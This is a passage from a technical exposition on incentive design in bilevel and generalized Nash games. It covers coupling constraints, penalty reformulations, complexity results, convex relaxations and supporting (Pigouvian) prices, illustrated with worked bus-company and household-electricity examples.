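The multiplier also works as a price. If the supplier replaced the limit with a fee of λ₁ per kilowatt-hour for household 1, that household would face the same first-order condition and choose the same amount. When the cable is full, each household's multiplier is 17 minus 1.5 times the amount it moves, so both multipliers are 5 when each household moves 8. A reward of 10 cents minus a fee of 5 cents leaves 5 cents, the same reward the supplier would offer if it had to respect the cable limit itself.

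At the equilibrium where household 1 moves 10 and household 2 moves 6, the multipliers are 2 and 8, as if the supplier had offered one household 8 cents and the other 2. So when the limit applies to the households instead of the supplier, the supplier no longer controls the effective prices. The total value is 288 cents at the equal split, 284 at this equilibrium, and about 277 at the most unequal equilibrium.

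At the split of 10 and 6, household 2 would pay almost 8 cents for a little more room, and household 1 would give some up for anything over 2 cents, but they cannot trade in this game. *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (2018) describes the same situation among electricity users who trade with each other, linking equal multipliers to a single price and unequal multipliers to price gaps that persist because nobody can profit from closing them.

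*The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (2019) bounds the loss in a simple case. Players share a fixed capacity that they can buy at a reserve price π, and the player who values it most would pay 1 per unit. Nobody who values a unit below π buys any, so every equilibrium achieves at least a fraction π of the best possible total. With equal multipliers, there is no loss because all the capacity goes to those who value it most.

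Equilibria with equal multipliers are called variational or normalized equilibria. Harwood and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players*, use a definition without multipliers, which also covers indivisible choices. An equilibrium is normalized if no jointly allowed set of actions would raise the sum of the agents' payoffs, where each agent's payoff is calculated as if the others kept their equilibrium actions. The split of 10 and 6 fails this test because shifting some room to household 2 raises the sum.

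Choosing equal multipliers assumes that the agents' costs are on a common scale, as *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* points out. Multiplying household 1's payoff by three doesn't change its decisions or the set of equilibria. But it triples household 1's multiplier, so the equilibrium with equal multipliers moves from 8 kilowatt-hours each to about 9.7 and 6.3. Payoffs in cents are on a common scale, though a cent may matter more to one household than to the other. Rosen's original definition allowed for this by fixing the multipliers in any chosen proportion. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), an equilibrium exists for every choice of positive proportions as long as the game is feasible.

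Lefebvre, Salas and Schmidt (2025), in *A One-Extra Player Reduction of GNEPs to NEPs*, turn many generalized Nash games into ordinary ones by adding a player who sets the fees. For the households, this player picks a fee for each household, between zero and some maximum, and collects it on every kilowatt-hour by which the total exceeds 16. When the cable is exactly full, the extra player collects nothing whatever fees it picks, so fees of 2 and 8 are as good for it as fees of 5 and 5. If the maximum is high enough, which here means above 17 cents, the households' equilibria are exactly those of the original game.

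For smooth convex problems, the method needs a condition that rules out degenerate constraints, and every agent must have some allowed action whatever the others do. Without the second requirement, two players can settle at a point that violates the constraints because neither can fix the violation alone, as in an example by Ba and Pang that Lefebvre and colleagues repeat.

### Participation and balanced budgets

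Agents enforce a participation requirement themselves by declining to take part. In a pricing problem that Schmidt and Beck discuss, the seller of an essential good could raise its price without limit. The usual remedy is to assume that the customer has an alternative that uses none of the seller's goods. Participation then becomes part of the agent's problem, and the seller has to compete with the alternative. The planner can also keep participation as a coupling constraint, which requires each agent's equilibrium payoff to be at least what it could get by staying out.

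An agent's payoff from staying out depends on what the others do. With the reward of 10 cents and a flat charge of 100, each household ends with 150 cents, compared with 126 without the scheme. But household 1 does better still if it can refuse while household 2 stays in. Household 1 then moves about 4.7 kilowatt-hours and household 2 about 11.3. Household 1 still receives half of the saving in generation cost, pays no charge, and ends with about 192 cents.

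Refusing is also better if the other household has refused, since joining alone brings only about 98 cents. So both refuse, and each is back at 126 cents. To keep both in the scheme, the supplier has to cut the flat charge to about 58 cents, which means paying each household about 42 cents net.

A balanced budget means that the planner pays out no more than it takes in. Whether this holds depends on the players' actions, so it is normally a coupling constraint, and a planner that predicts the equilibrium wrongly can lose money. Kim and Zhu describe a lottery whose rules enforce this requirement. If the players' total investment is less than the prize, the planner cancels the lottery and returns the money. The planner then can't lose money whatever the players do, but the players have to account for a possible cancellation when they decide how much to invest.

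### Requirements at every equilibrium

When the game has several equilibria, a coupling constraint may hold at some and fail at others. Under the heavier congestion, a subsidy of 6 gives the bus companies three equilibria, (2, 2), (6, 0) and (0, 6), which provide 8, 6 and 18 shuttle-loads of seats respectively. An optimistic planner that needs 15 shuttle-loads can use this subsidy by assuming the companies will settle at (0, 6). A pessimistic planner can't, because the other two equilibria provide too few seats.

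The pessimistic problem also requires an equilibrium to exist, which rules out some incentives that would otherwise pass. Under the milder congestion, suppose the planner replaces the subsidy with a bonus of 40 for whichever company runs more trips, split if they tie. If company 2 runs its usual 6 trips, company 1 gains by running slightly more than 6. When one company is ahead, either it gains by cutting back towards the other's level or, if it already runs its preferred number, its rival gains by overtaking it. At a tie, each gains by running slightly more. No pair of actions is an equilibrium, so "every equilibrium provides 15 shuttle-loads" is vacuously true and does not guarantee that the companies provide 15.

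*On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) points out that two earlier papers leave out the requirement that a response exists. It adds that this omission also makes the planner's objective wrong, because the largest value over an empty set is minus infinity by convention, and a planner that minimizes its cost would count that as the best possible result. The optimistic problem needs no extra condition because the planner has to name an equilibrium at which the constraint holds.

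### Removing coupling constraints

Henke and colleagues show that, in linear problems with one agent and an optimistic planner, the planner can do without coupling constraints. The constraints are therefore not what makes these problems difficult, even though they can break the feasible set into pieces. Henke and colleagues add a variable ε to the agent's problem that must be at least as large as the worst violation of the constraints. The agent is indifferent to ε, so the optimistic assumption lets the planner pick the smallest value. The planner's objective then includes a penalty of κε in place of the constraints. They prove that some finite κ gives exactly the same optimal solutions as the original problem.

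Their proof did not show how to calculate κ efficiently. Lefebvre and Schmidt have since answered that question, according to the paper on the pessimistic case.

Sugishita and Carvalho found a gap in the theorem. In their counterexample, the planner wants a number u to be as low as possible, the agent responds with u or −1, whichever is larger, and the planner requires the response to be at least zero. The best choice is u = 0. If a penalty replaces the requirement, the planner can lower u without limit, because the response never falls below −1 and the penalty therefore never exceeds κ. The theorem must therefore also assume that the penalized problem has a finite optimum, which holds whenever the incentives and actions lie in bounded ranges.

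The bus companies' payoffs are quadratic, so the linear theorem does not cover them, but the same penalty can still be used to show the effect of removing the constraint. Suppose the planner that wants 12 free trips can use any subsidy but is charged 30 for each missing shuttle-load of seats. The range of allowed subsidies then has no gap, and the best subsidy is still 15, at a cost of 9. A subsidy of 12 leaves the planner 3 shuttle-loads short and costs 90. A method that starts from zero and moves only while the cost falls still stops at 7.5, because the penalty makes the cost rise where the gap used to begin.

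The theory leads to a similar conclusion for linear problems. Deciding whether the planner can reach a given cost is NP-complete with or without coupling constraints, so no known method is fast on every instance. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the planner controls a single number between 0 and 1 and has no coupling constraints. Henke and colleagues' result is still useful because it lets researchers apply theorems and algorithms for problems without coupling constraints to problems that have them. But the difficulty comes from having to predict the agent's best response, which the planner must still do after the constraints are removed.

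Henke and colleagues extend the result to a pessimistic planner with one agent by converting the problem into an optimistic one and then penalizing violations. Aussel and colleagues note that the optimistic problem with several agents reduces to one with a single agent, so the method still applies. For a pessimistic planner with several agents, the direct penalty can fail even when everything is linear.

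They demonstrate this with an example they obtained using OpenAI's GPT. The planner chooses p, which must be 0 or 1 for an equilibrium to exist, and q between 0 and 1, and wants p to be low. One agent's equilibrium action c is zero if q is positive, but can be anything from 0 to 1 if q is zero. The planner requires q + c ≤ p at every equilibrium. With p = 0, the worst violation is q when q is positive and 1 when q is zero, so the planner can make the violation arbitrarily small but never remove it. No finite penalty is therefore large enough. The penalized cost gets arbitrarily close to 0, while the true optimum is 1.

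## Why the planner's problem is hard, and what a convex approximation replaces

A convex approximation changes the equilibrium conditions to make the agents' equilibrium easier to predict. Whether the planner can use the result depends on which condition the approximation changes.

### How hard the problem is

Complexity theorists study the planner's problem as a yes-or-no question of whether the planner can reach a cost of t or less. Such a question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them, which nobody has found, would give a fast method for every question in NP.

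Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bi-level problems with a single agent are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aussel and colleagues prove that the yes-or-no version of the optimistic problem is still NP-complete with several agents, and so no harder in this sense, provided that everything is linear and the agents affect each other only through their constraints.

The proof relies on a reduction to a single artificial agent, which maximizes the sum of the bus companies' payoffs, with the rival's trips in each payoff fixed at the planner's guess. If the planner offers a subsidy of 6 and guesses 6 trips each, the artificial agent responds with 3 trips each. The response matches the guess only when the planner guesses the equilibrium, 4 trips each. The reduction adds a copy of the agents' actions and a few constraints, so the problem doesn't grow much.

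A pessimistic planner asks whether some incentive keeps the cost at t or less at every equilibrium. Finding such an incentive doesn't prove that the answer is yes, because the proof must also rule out every equilibrium with a cost above t. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions like this, which ask whether some choice makes an easily checked condition hold whatever happens next. Aussel and colleagues show that the pessimistic problem with several agents is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is among the hardest in that class. Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same, it can't be efficiently converted into the optimistic problem. With one agent, the two problems don't differ in this way.

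Two agents are enough for this result, even without coupling constraints, because a game with linear payoffs can force a variable to be 0 or 1. Suppose agent 1 picks y between 0 and 1, and agent 2 picks the largest u that is at most both y and 1 − y. If agent 1 has an allowed action only when u ≤ 0, an equilibrium can exist only at y = 0 or y = 1. Aussel and colleagues use this construction to encode a problem known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, in which one player takes some items and the other packs the most valuable load it can from the rest.

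These results describe the worst case. A planner with one subsidy and two bus companies only has to check three ranges of p.

### Rewriting the equilibrium with first-order conditions

Solvers need equations and inequalities instead of the statement "x is an equilibrium". For the bus companies, the first-order conditions are

x₁ ≥ 0, F₁ ≥ 0, x₁F₁ = 0
x₂ ≥ 0, F₂ ≥ 0, x₂F₂ = 0,

where F₁ = x₁ + x₂/2 − p and F₂ = x₁/2 + x₂ − 6 as before. The last condition on each line is called complementarity.

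The non-convexity comes from the two products, since everything else here is linear. A subsidy of 0 leads to trips (0, 6), and a subsidy of 12 leads to (12, 0). Their average, a subsidy of 6 with trips (6, 3), satisfies all the linear conditions. But x₁F₁ is then 9 instead of 0, and the equilibrium at that subsidy is (4, 4).

In *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) identify products of the planner's variables and the agents' variables as a second source of non-convexity. A subsidy per trip is a separate term in F₁, so it creates no such product. If the planner could also widen the road, the congestion coefficient would become a variable, and F₁ would contain its product with x₂. A cap on the subsidy bill, p·x₁, also adds such a product.

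### Rewriting it with payoffs

The other standard rewriting compares each agent's payoff uᵢ with the best it could get. Let the value function vᵢ(p, x₋ᵢ) be agent i's highest possible payoff, given the incentive p and the others' actions x₋ᵢ. Then x is an equilibrium exactly when uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every agent. Computing vᵢ means solving the agent's problem, so it has a simple formula only in simple games.

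For company 1, let b = p − x₂/2, the marginal payoff of its first trip. Its payoff u₁ is b·x₁ − x₁²/2, and v₁ is b²/2 when b is positive and zero otherwise. The function v₁ is convex in p and x₂, but the constraint v₁ − u₁ ≤ 0 is non-convex because u₁ contains the products p·x₁ and x₁x₂.

Duality replaces v₁ with an upper bound that is easier to write down. Suppose company 1 received an extra μ ≥ 0 per trip and could run a negative number of trips. Its best payoff would be (b + μ)²/2, which is never less than v₁. If its actual payoff u₁ reaches this bound for some μ, company 1 must be playing a best response. The amount by which it falls short is

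(b + μ)²/2 − u₁ = (b + μ − x₁)²/2 + μx₁.

The first term on the right measures the error in the first-order condition, and the second is the complementarity product. Both terms are nonnegative when x₁ is nonnegative, so the shortfall is zero only when both conditions hold. The two reformulations therefore describe the same equilibria.

Dey, Jalilzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilevel Market Equilibrium Model for Natural Gas Pipeline Network Operations*, compare one complementarity version and four duality versions of the planner's problem with a single agent. When the agent's problem is convex, all five versions permit the same responses, each a true best response. The planner's problem is still non-convex in all five.

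### When the rewriting is faithful

A rewriting can admit false equilibria or miss true ones. Concave payoffs and convex constraints prevent the first error.

The KKT reformulation can miss true equilibria when an agent has no action that satisfies all its constraints with room to spare. Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*, therefore assume that every agent has such an action at every incentive, which is known as Slater's condition. Together with concave payoffs and convex constraints, this ensures that the reformulated problem has the same global optima as the original.

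In one example, a planner wants the lowest p that leaves an agent an allowed action. The agent picks two numbers, a and b, to make a as low as possible, subject to a² ≤ b + p and a² ≤ −b. The lowest such p is 0, where the only allowed point is a = b = 0. The first-order condition requires multipliers on the constraints that offset the agent's gain from lowering a, but a² has zero slope at a = 0, so no such multipliers exist. Replacing the agent's problem with its first-order condition therefore excludes the planner's solution.

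Local optima need more care, because the rewritten problem can have some that the original lacks. In another of their examples, each of two agents wants to do as much as possible, up to 1 − p or 1 + p, whichever is less. The planner minimizes

(p − 1)² + (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)².

The optimum is p = 1/3, at a cost of 2/3. At p = 0 both limits bind, and a solver may put the whole multiplier on the limit 1 + p. Complementarity then requires that limit to keep binding as p changes slightly, and it can do so only if p falls. A lower p raises the planner's cost, so the solver stops at p = 0 with a cost of 1. Putting the multiplier on the other limit would let the solver continue to p = 1/3.

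Each bus company has only one constraint, with one possible multiplier, so the companies can't cause this error. In the seating example, the search stopped at a subsidy of 7.5, which is a genuine local optimum of the planner's problem.

Chaipunya and colleagues also propose an extension to agents who share a limit but don't otherwise affect each other's payoffs. They claim that the equilibria are then exactly the solutions of a single problem that maximizes the sum of the payoffs, but an equilibrium doesn't always maximize that sum. Suppose two agents each choose a number, the total can't exceed 1, and each agent's payoff is minus the squared distance between its number and 1. The split of 0.2 and 0.8 is an equilibrium because neither agent can increase its own number, but only 0.5 each maximizes the sum.

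### Four ways to get a convex problem

In the seating example, the planner wants 12 free trips and needs 15 shuttle-loads of seats, so it minimizes (x₁ − 12)² subject to x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 15. The simplest approximation drops both complementarity conditions and keeps the linear ones. Every equilibrium satisfies the remaining conditions, so this is a relaxation.

A tighter relaxation bounds the products. If the subsidy can't exceed 15, then at any equilibrium x₁ is at most 15, F₁ at most 3, x₂ at most 6 and F₂ at most 1.5. Since at least one number in each pair is zero, every equilibrium satisfies

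x₁/15 + F₁/3 ≤ 1 and x₂/6 + F₂/1.5 ≤ 1.

The planner can also restrict the problem to a range where the response is simple. The response is a straight line for subsidies from 3 to 12, so the restricted problem is convex. Kim and Zhu's convex program for lotteries also starts as a restriction.

| Problem | Type | Cost | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 9 | Trips (15, 0), subsidy 15 |
| Without complementarity | Relaxation | 0 | Trips (12, 1), any subsidy up to 12.5 |
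| With bounded products | Relaxation | 0 | Trips (12, 1), subsidy from 11.9 to 12.5 |
| Subsidies from 3 to 12 only | Restriction | 36 | Trips (6, 3), subsidy 7.5 |

Bounding the products narrows the range of possible subsidies but doesn't improve the bound on the cost. Splitting the problem into two cases does. If company 2 runs no trips, company 1 must run at least 15, and the cost is 9. If F₂ = 0, company 1 can run at most 6 trips, and the cost is 36. The lower cost, 9, is the true optimum.

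In *Globally Solving a Class of Bilevel Programs with Spatial Price Equilibrium Constraints*, Goyal and Richard (2023) explain that bounding the products is often impractical because the multipliers have no known upper limit. A guessed limit that is too low can exclude the true optimum.

They also give an example in which dropping complementarity provides no bound at all. A firm decides whether to build a plant and how many units x to sell in a market where the equilibrium price is 10 − 2x. The plant costs 0.5 and each unit costs 0.5, so the maximum profit is 10.78, from selling about 2.4 units. Without complementarity, both the price and the profit can rise without limit in the relaxed problem.

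Goyal and Richard use duality to replace price times quantity with another expression for the firm's revenue. The new expression equals price times quantity at every equilibrium and is never larger elsewhere in the relaxed problem. With the new objective and the same constraints, the solver got a first bound of 11.12 and solved the problem without splitting it into subproblems. With the original objective, it took 31 subproblems. This method works only if the equilibrium minimizes a single function, as it does for the bus companies.

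A fourth approach, semidefinite relaxation, collects p, x₁ and x₂ in a vector w and replaces each product wᵢwⱼ with a new variable, the entry Wᵢⱼ of a matrix W. The complementarity conditions are then linear in w and W. The exact constraint, W = wwᵀ, is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that vᵀ(W − wwᵀ)v ≥ 0 for every vector v. If the solution satisfies W = wwᵀ anyway, the relaxation is exact.

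Gao, Tang and Yuan (2026), in *Max-Min Bilinear Completely Positive Programs*, construct a sequence of increasingly tight semidefinite problems for contests in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They use a rank test on the solution to confirm exactness. They also point out that the standard methods enlarge one of the two sets in their problem and shrink the other, so the optimum of the combined approximation may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true optimum.

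### Simplifying the agents' own problem

Relaxing an agent's non-convex problem gives the agent more options, but it does not necessarily let the planner achieve more. It can even remove all of the planner's feasible choices, which relaxing the planner's own problem could never do. Suppose a regulator fixes the households' reward at 10 cents and the charger stops at 16 kilowatt-hours. Without the charger's limit, the households would move 20 kilowatt-hours and overload the cable, so the supplier would have no feasible choice.

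The gas model of Dey and colleagues has this difficulty. The planner is a market that determines how much gas each producer injects and each consumer receives. The agent is a pipeline operator that sets flows and pressures to minimize compressor work. In each pipe, the drop in squared pressure is proportional to the square of the flow, and this equation makes the operator's problem non-convex.

Dey and colleagues change the operator's problem in two ways. They fix the direction of flow in every pipe, which removes options. They also replace the curve relating flow to pressure with the whole region between the curve and a straight line joining its ends, which adds options. In a test on a six-node network, the changes made no difference to the best solution they found. With or without them, the market's objective was 241.95 and consumers received 123.7 of the 130 kilograms per second they requested.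 This doesn't guarantee the same result on another network.

*A Convex Formulation of Game-theoretic Hierarchical Routing* (Lee, Donnel and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the inequalities from the agents' game. The planner assigns waypoints to aircraft, which then choose trajectories in a game where each one's objective is, for example, to stay in formation with the others. Limits on position, speed and acceleration would introduce complementarity. Without them, the only constraints are the linear equations of motion, and the first-order conditions are linear too.

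The planner then picks a second set of trajectories that does respect the limits, with a penalty on their squared distance from the equilibrium trajectories. The problem is convex except for the yes-or-no choice of waypoints. A branch-and-bound method solves it globally by repeatedly splitting the problem and discarding parts that can't contain the optimum. In a test with two aircraft, including the formation preference changed the best waypoints for both.

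The result is a global optimum of the changed problem, which is neither a relaxation nor a restriction of the original. If the bus companies could run negative numbers of trips, a subsidy of 15 would lead to 16 and −2 trips. The nearest allowed point is (16, 0), but the true equilibrium is (15, 0). The two differ because company 1 runs 16 trips in response to congestion relief that company 2 can't provide.

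If the equilibrium trajectories in Lee and colleagues' model respect every limit, they are also an equilibrium of the original game. This simple check can confirm the model's prediction for the chosen waypoints, but its predictions for other waypoints may still be wrong.

### Testing the answer

Suppose the relaxation with bounded products returns a subsidy of 12 and trips (12, 1). To test this answer, the planner fixes the subsidy at 12 and recomputes the equilibrium, which is (12, 0). This equilibrium provides only 12 shuttle-loads, so the planner can't use the subsidy. The relaxation's cost of 0 is still a valid lower bound, and the usable subsidy of 15 gives an upper bound of 9. An approximation passes the test when the recomputed equilibrium meets the planner's requirements at a cost equal to the lower bound.

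Zhu and Boedecker recommend rechecking the planner's objective and constraints after recomputing the response. The new response may violate a coupling constraint or differ from the one an optimistic planner assumed.

The planner can also measure what each agent would gain by deviating from the predicted actions. At (12, 1), company 1 could raise its payoff from 66 to 66.125 by running 11.5 trips, and company 2 could raise its payoff from −0.5 to 0 by running none.

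Zhu and Boedecker prove a bound on this gain that doesn't require solving the agent's problem again. If all the first-order conditions except complementarity hold, an agent's possible gain is at most the sum of its complementarity products. Here the bounds are 6 for company 1 and 1 for company 2, which are valid but loose.

Dey and colleagues explain why a dual bound can be loose by splitting the gap between an agent's payoff and its bound into three nonnegative parts: what the agent could gain, the gap that would remain with the best multipliers, and the loss from using worse ones. With μ = 0.5, company 1's dual bound is 72, which is 6 above its payoff. The company's possible gain accounts for 0.125 of this gap, the second part is zero, and the choice of μ accounts for the remaining 5.875. Setting μ = 0 would lower the bound to 66.125.

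Dey and colleagues state that complementarity products alone provide no such bound without further constants. Zhu and Boedecker's result shows that the products do provide one when the other conditions hold exactly. If those conditions hold only approximately, as in most numerical solutions, the bound must also include their errors.

If an agent's payoff curves downward at a rate of at least c, and the agent could gain at most ε by changing its action, then that action is within √(2ε/c) of its best response. But in a game, every agent can be close to its best response while their actions are far from the equilibrium. Suppose the subsidy is 6 and congestion costs each bus company 0.99x₁x₂. When company 1 runs 6 trips and company 2 runs none, company 1 can't gain by deviating and company 2 could gain only about 0.002, but in the only equilibrium each company runs about 3 trips.

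Small gains also don't show that the planner has found the best incentive. With the exact pipe equations, one of Dey and colleagues' duality versions gave a solution that met their tolerances for feasibility and the operator's first-order conditions, but the market's objective was 1.3% worse than in the best known solution and consumers received 3.4% less gas.

To judge an incentive, the planner needs a lower bound on the planner's cost under any incentive. Zhu and Boedecker's method allows the complementarity products to sum to at most ε, then gradually reduces ε. The problem for each ε is a relaxation, so its global minimum is a lower bound. But these problems are still non-convex, so a solver may find only a local minimum, whose cost is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

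In one of their examples, a convex relaxation provides the missing bound. Drivers choose among three routes, one of which uses a central link that attracts too much traffic. Without a toll, the total travel time is 59.89. Their method finds a toll of 2.03, which reduces it to 48.18. The relaxation lets the authority assign the routes itself, which makes the problem convex. The lowest total is then almost exactly the same, so no other toll could reduce travel time much further.

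## Exact case one: a separate price for each agent

When the planner could subsidize only company 1, the relaxation without complementarity had its optimum at trips (12, 1), which no subsidy could produce. If the planner can also pay or charge company 2, it can produce those trips with subsidies of 12.5 per trip for company 1 and 1 per trip for company 2. With one price per agent, the planner can choose the actions it wants and then calculate the prices that make them an equilibrium, instead of searching over incentives and predicting an equilibrium for each.

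### Choose the target, then the prices

In the first step, the planner ignores the game and solves

choose x to minimize the planner's cost
subject to the planner's requirements and the agents' own limits.

This problem is convex if the planner's cost and requirements are convex functions of the actions alone. Its solution, x†, is the target.

In the second step, the planner sets each agent's price to

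pᵢ = −∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ, calculated at x†,

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff without the incentive. An agent that would lose 3 per unit by doing slightly more than the target receives 3 per unit, and one that would gain 3 pays 3. These are the target's supporting prices.

Suppose each payoff is concave in the agent's own action and the game satisfies Rosen's condition. Under the supporting prices, every agent's marginal payoff at the target, ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + pᵢ, is zero. The price adds a linear term to the payoff, so the payoff stays concave and is highest where its slope is zero. No agent gains by changing only its own action, so the target is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because per-unit prices don't affect Rosen's condition.

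As with the two households, letting the planner choose the actions directly is a relaxation. The relaxation is exact because the supporting prices achieve its optimum.

Choosing actions instead of prices can turn a non-convex problem into a convex one. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, give the example of a seller whose product costs 1 per unit to make and whose only customer values x units at √x. At a price of p the customer buys 1/(4p²) units, so the profit is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), which is not concave in p. The price that sells x units is 1/(2√x), so the profit in terms of x is √x/2 − x, which is concave and peaks at x = 1/16, where the price is 2. They treat road tolls the same way, because travel time may not be convex in the tolls even when it is convex in the traffic on each road.

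The second step is an inverse optimization problem, which starts from a decision and finds an objective that makes that decision optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, list the design of prices and incentives among the method's uses. In a game, the planner can solve this problem for one agent at a time, holding the others' actions at the target.

### Two prices for the bus companies

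Suppose the planner needs 15 shuttle-loads of seats and wants to minimize x₁² + x₂², perhaps because the neighbors of each company's depot mind every extra departure more than the last. The target problem is

choose x₁ and x₂ to minimize x₁² + x₂²
subject to x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 15.

The solution is (1.5, 4.5), at a cost of 22.5. Without an incentive, company 1's marginal payoff there is −1.5 − 2.25 = −3.75, and company 2's is 6 − 4.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The supporting prices are therefore 3.75 and −0.75, which means the planner pays company 1 for each trip and charges company 2.

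If company 2 runs 4.5 trips, company 1's payoff is

3.75x₁ − x₁²/2 − 2.25x₁ = 1.5x₁ − x₁²/2,

which is highest at x₁ = 1.5. If company 1 runs 1.5 trips, company 2's payoff is

5.25x₂ − x₂²/2 − 0.75x₂ = 4.5x₂ − x₂²/2,

which is highest at x₂ = 4.5. Both companies are playing their best responses.

The second price also connects the two separate parts of the admissible set. When the planner could subsidize only company 1, the subsidy had to be at most 7.5 or at least 15. With two prices, the planner can raise company 1's subsidy from 7.5 to 15 and keep exactly 15 shuttle-loads, as long as it raises company 2's price from 0 to 1.5 at the same time. The set of admissible price pairs is still not convex, because the average of (7.5, 0) and (15, 0) provides too few seats. The planner optimizes over actions because the admissible actions do form a convex set.

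### Why straight-line rules are enough

The control theorists Zheng and Basar (1982) used the same two steps in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*. They first take the planner's best possible outcome as the target, then look for an incentive that attains it. In their setting, the planner responds to a single agent's action x with an action y. If the agent's cost is strictly convex, the pairs (x, y) that the agent likes at least as much as the target form a rounded set with the target on its edge. Some straight line therefore touches this set only at the target, and the planner announces that line as its rule. Every other point on the line is worse for the agent, so the agent chooses the target.

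In the earlier example, where the agent's cost was y² + x² − xy and the planner wanted x = 5 and y = 0, the touching line is y = 2x − 10, the same rule that reduced the planner's cost to zero.

The construction works only if small changes in y at the target affect the agent's cost. Suppose the planner had wanted x = 5 and y = 2.5. At that point a small change in y has no effect on the agent's cost, but a slightly lower x reduces it, so the agent would choose a different point under any straight-line rule through the target. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Existence conditions for an optimal affine leader function*, prove that, for smooth costs and a rounded set, a straight-line rule can reach the target if and only if small changes in y there affect the agent's cost. Money payments always meet this condition, because an extra cent is worth a cent to the agent whatever action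 the agent takes.

Vasileiou and colleagues compare affine charges (a price per unit plus a lump sum) with other convex charges in games with several agents. Each agent's charge depends only on its own action, and convexity means that each extra unit adds at least as much to the charge as the one before. A reward counts as a negative charge. An affine rule can reach the planner's target with any chosen payment at that target. Their Lemma 1 states that, if the game satisfies Rosen's condition, no other rule in this class with the same target and the same payment there charges any agent less than the affine rule does at any action.

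At the target, every smooth rule that supports it must charge the same amount and have the same slope, because the slope has to cancel the same marginal payoff. The affine rule is therefore tangent to all the others at the target, and a convex curve never falls below its tangent.

So all the rules cost the planner the same at the target, and away from it the affine rule pays the agents at least as much as any other. For example, the planner could replace company 1's payment of 3.75x₁ with 3.75x₁ − (x₁ − 1.5)². Both rules pay 5.625 at the target of 1.5 trips, but for 3 trips the curved rule pays 9 and the affine rule pays 11.25.

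### Pigouvian taxes

If the target is the social optimum, the supporting prices are Pigouvian taxes or subsidies. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that a tax on an activity should equal the harm it does to others. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's externality as the marginal social cost of its action minus the marginal cost to the agent. At a social optimum where no limit binds, the marginal social cost is zero. A charge equal to the externality then cancels the agent's own marginal payoff, so it is the supporting price.

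The 10-cent reward that leads the two households to their social optimum is a Pigouvian subsidy, because it equals the benefit that each household provides to the other but ignores.

When the cable limits the households to 8 kilowatt-hours each, the supporting price is the benefit to the other household minus the shadow price of the cable capacity used. Another kilowatt-hour from household 1 would benefit household 2 by 11 cents. One more kilowatt-hour of capacity would raise the total value by 6 cents, which is the shadow price. The supporting price is therefore 11 − 6 = 5 cents, the same reward as before. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) uses shadow prices in this way for problems with many participants and proves that the resulting equilibrium is the constrained optimum.

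A planner with a different goal may need very different prices. At (1.5, 4.5), each trip by company 1 adds 2.25 to company 2's congestion costs. A planner that cared only about the two companies' total payoff would tax company 1 for this, while the planner that needs seats pays it 3.75.

### When the planner bears the bill

So far the planner's cost has depended only on the actions. If the planner also counts what it pays, it has to add the bill, which is the sum of pᵢxᵢ. The supporting prices are functions of the target, so the bill is too. For the bus companies it is

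(x₁ + x₂/2)x₁ + (x₁/2 + x₂ − 6)x₂ = x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ − 6x₂.

The bill is convex, so the planner can add it to its cost and still solve a convex problem. At (1.5, 4.5) the bill is 2.25 and the total is 24.75. The best target is now (0, 5), where company 2 pays 1 per trip and the planner collects 5, so the total is 25 − 5 = 20.

With quadratic payoffs, the bill's second derivatives form the same matrix as Rosen's test with equal weights. The bill is therefore convex if the game passes the test with equal weights, but not if it passes only with unequal weights. In the earlier example where ∇F had rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), every price list leads to a unique equilibrium, but the bill contains x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂², which is not convex.

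With other payoffs, the bill can fail to be convex even for a single agent. Suppose an agent's marginal cost is 1 − e^(−x). This rises with x, so the agent has one best response to every price. To induce x, the planner must pay 1 − e^(−x) per unit, and its bill is

x(1 − e^(−x)).

The second derivative is (2 − x)e^(−x), which is negative above x = 2. Beyond that point the price has almost reached its ceiling of 1, so the planner can get more units without paying much more for the ones it already buys.

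This can mislead a planner that searches step by step. If each unit is worth 1.05 to the planner and the agent can supply at most 10, the planner's profit first peaks at about 0.42, when x ≈ 1.16, then falls before rising to 0.50 at x = 10. A search that starts from zero and continues only while profit rises stops at the first peak and misses the higher profit at x = 10.

Roth and colleagues identify a class of costs that avoids this problem. If multiplying all of an agent's actions by s always multiplies its cost by s^k, the cost is homogeneous of degree k, and by Euler's theorem the bill is exactly k times the cost. For example, a convex cost of x³ gives a bill of 3x³, but the cost whose marginal cost is 1 − e^(−x) is not homogeneous. The result covers a single agent with several kinds of action.

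Matt and colleagues find that when a fixed payment rule must cover many situations, the planner's expected cost, including payments, is generally not convex in the rule's parameters.

### Lump sums and participation

If the planner can freely add lump sums, such as the flat charge on the two households, the bill no longer affects which target is best.

In practice, agents may leave if the planner charges too much. Suppose the agent with marginal cost 1 − e^(−x) gets zero by staying out. The planner can then charge a lump sum that leaves the agent just willing to take part. This reduces the planner's net payment to the agent's cost, x + e^(−x) − 1, which is convex everywhere. The planner's profit becomes 0.05x + 1 − e^(−x), which rises until x = 10, where it reaches 1.50.

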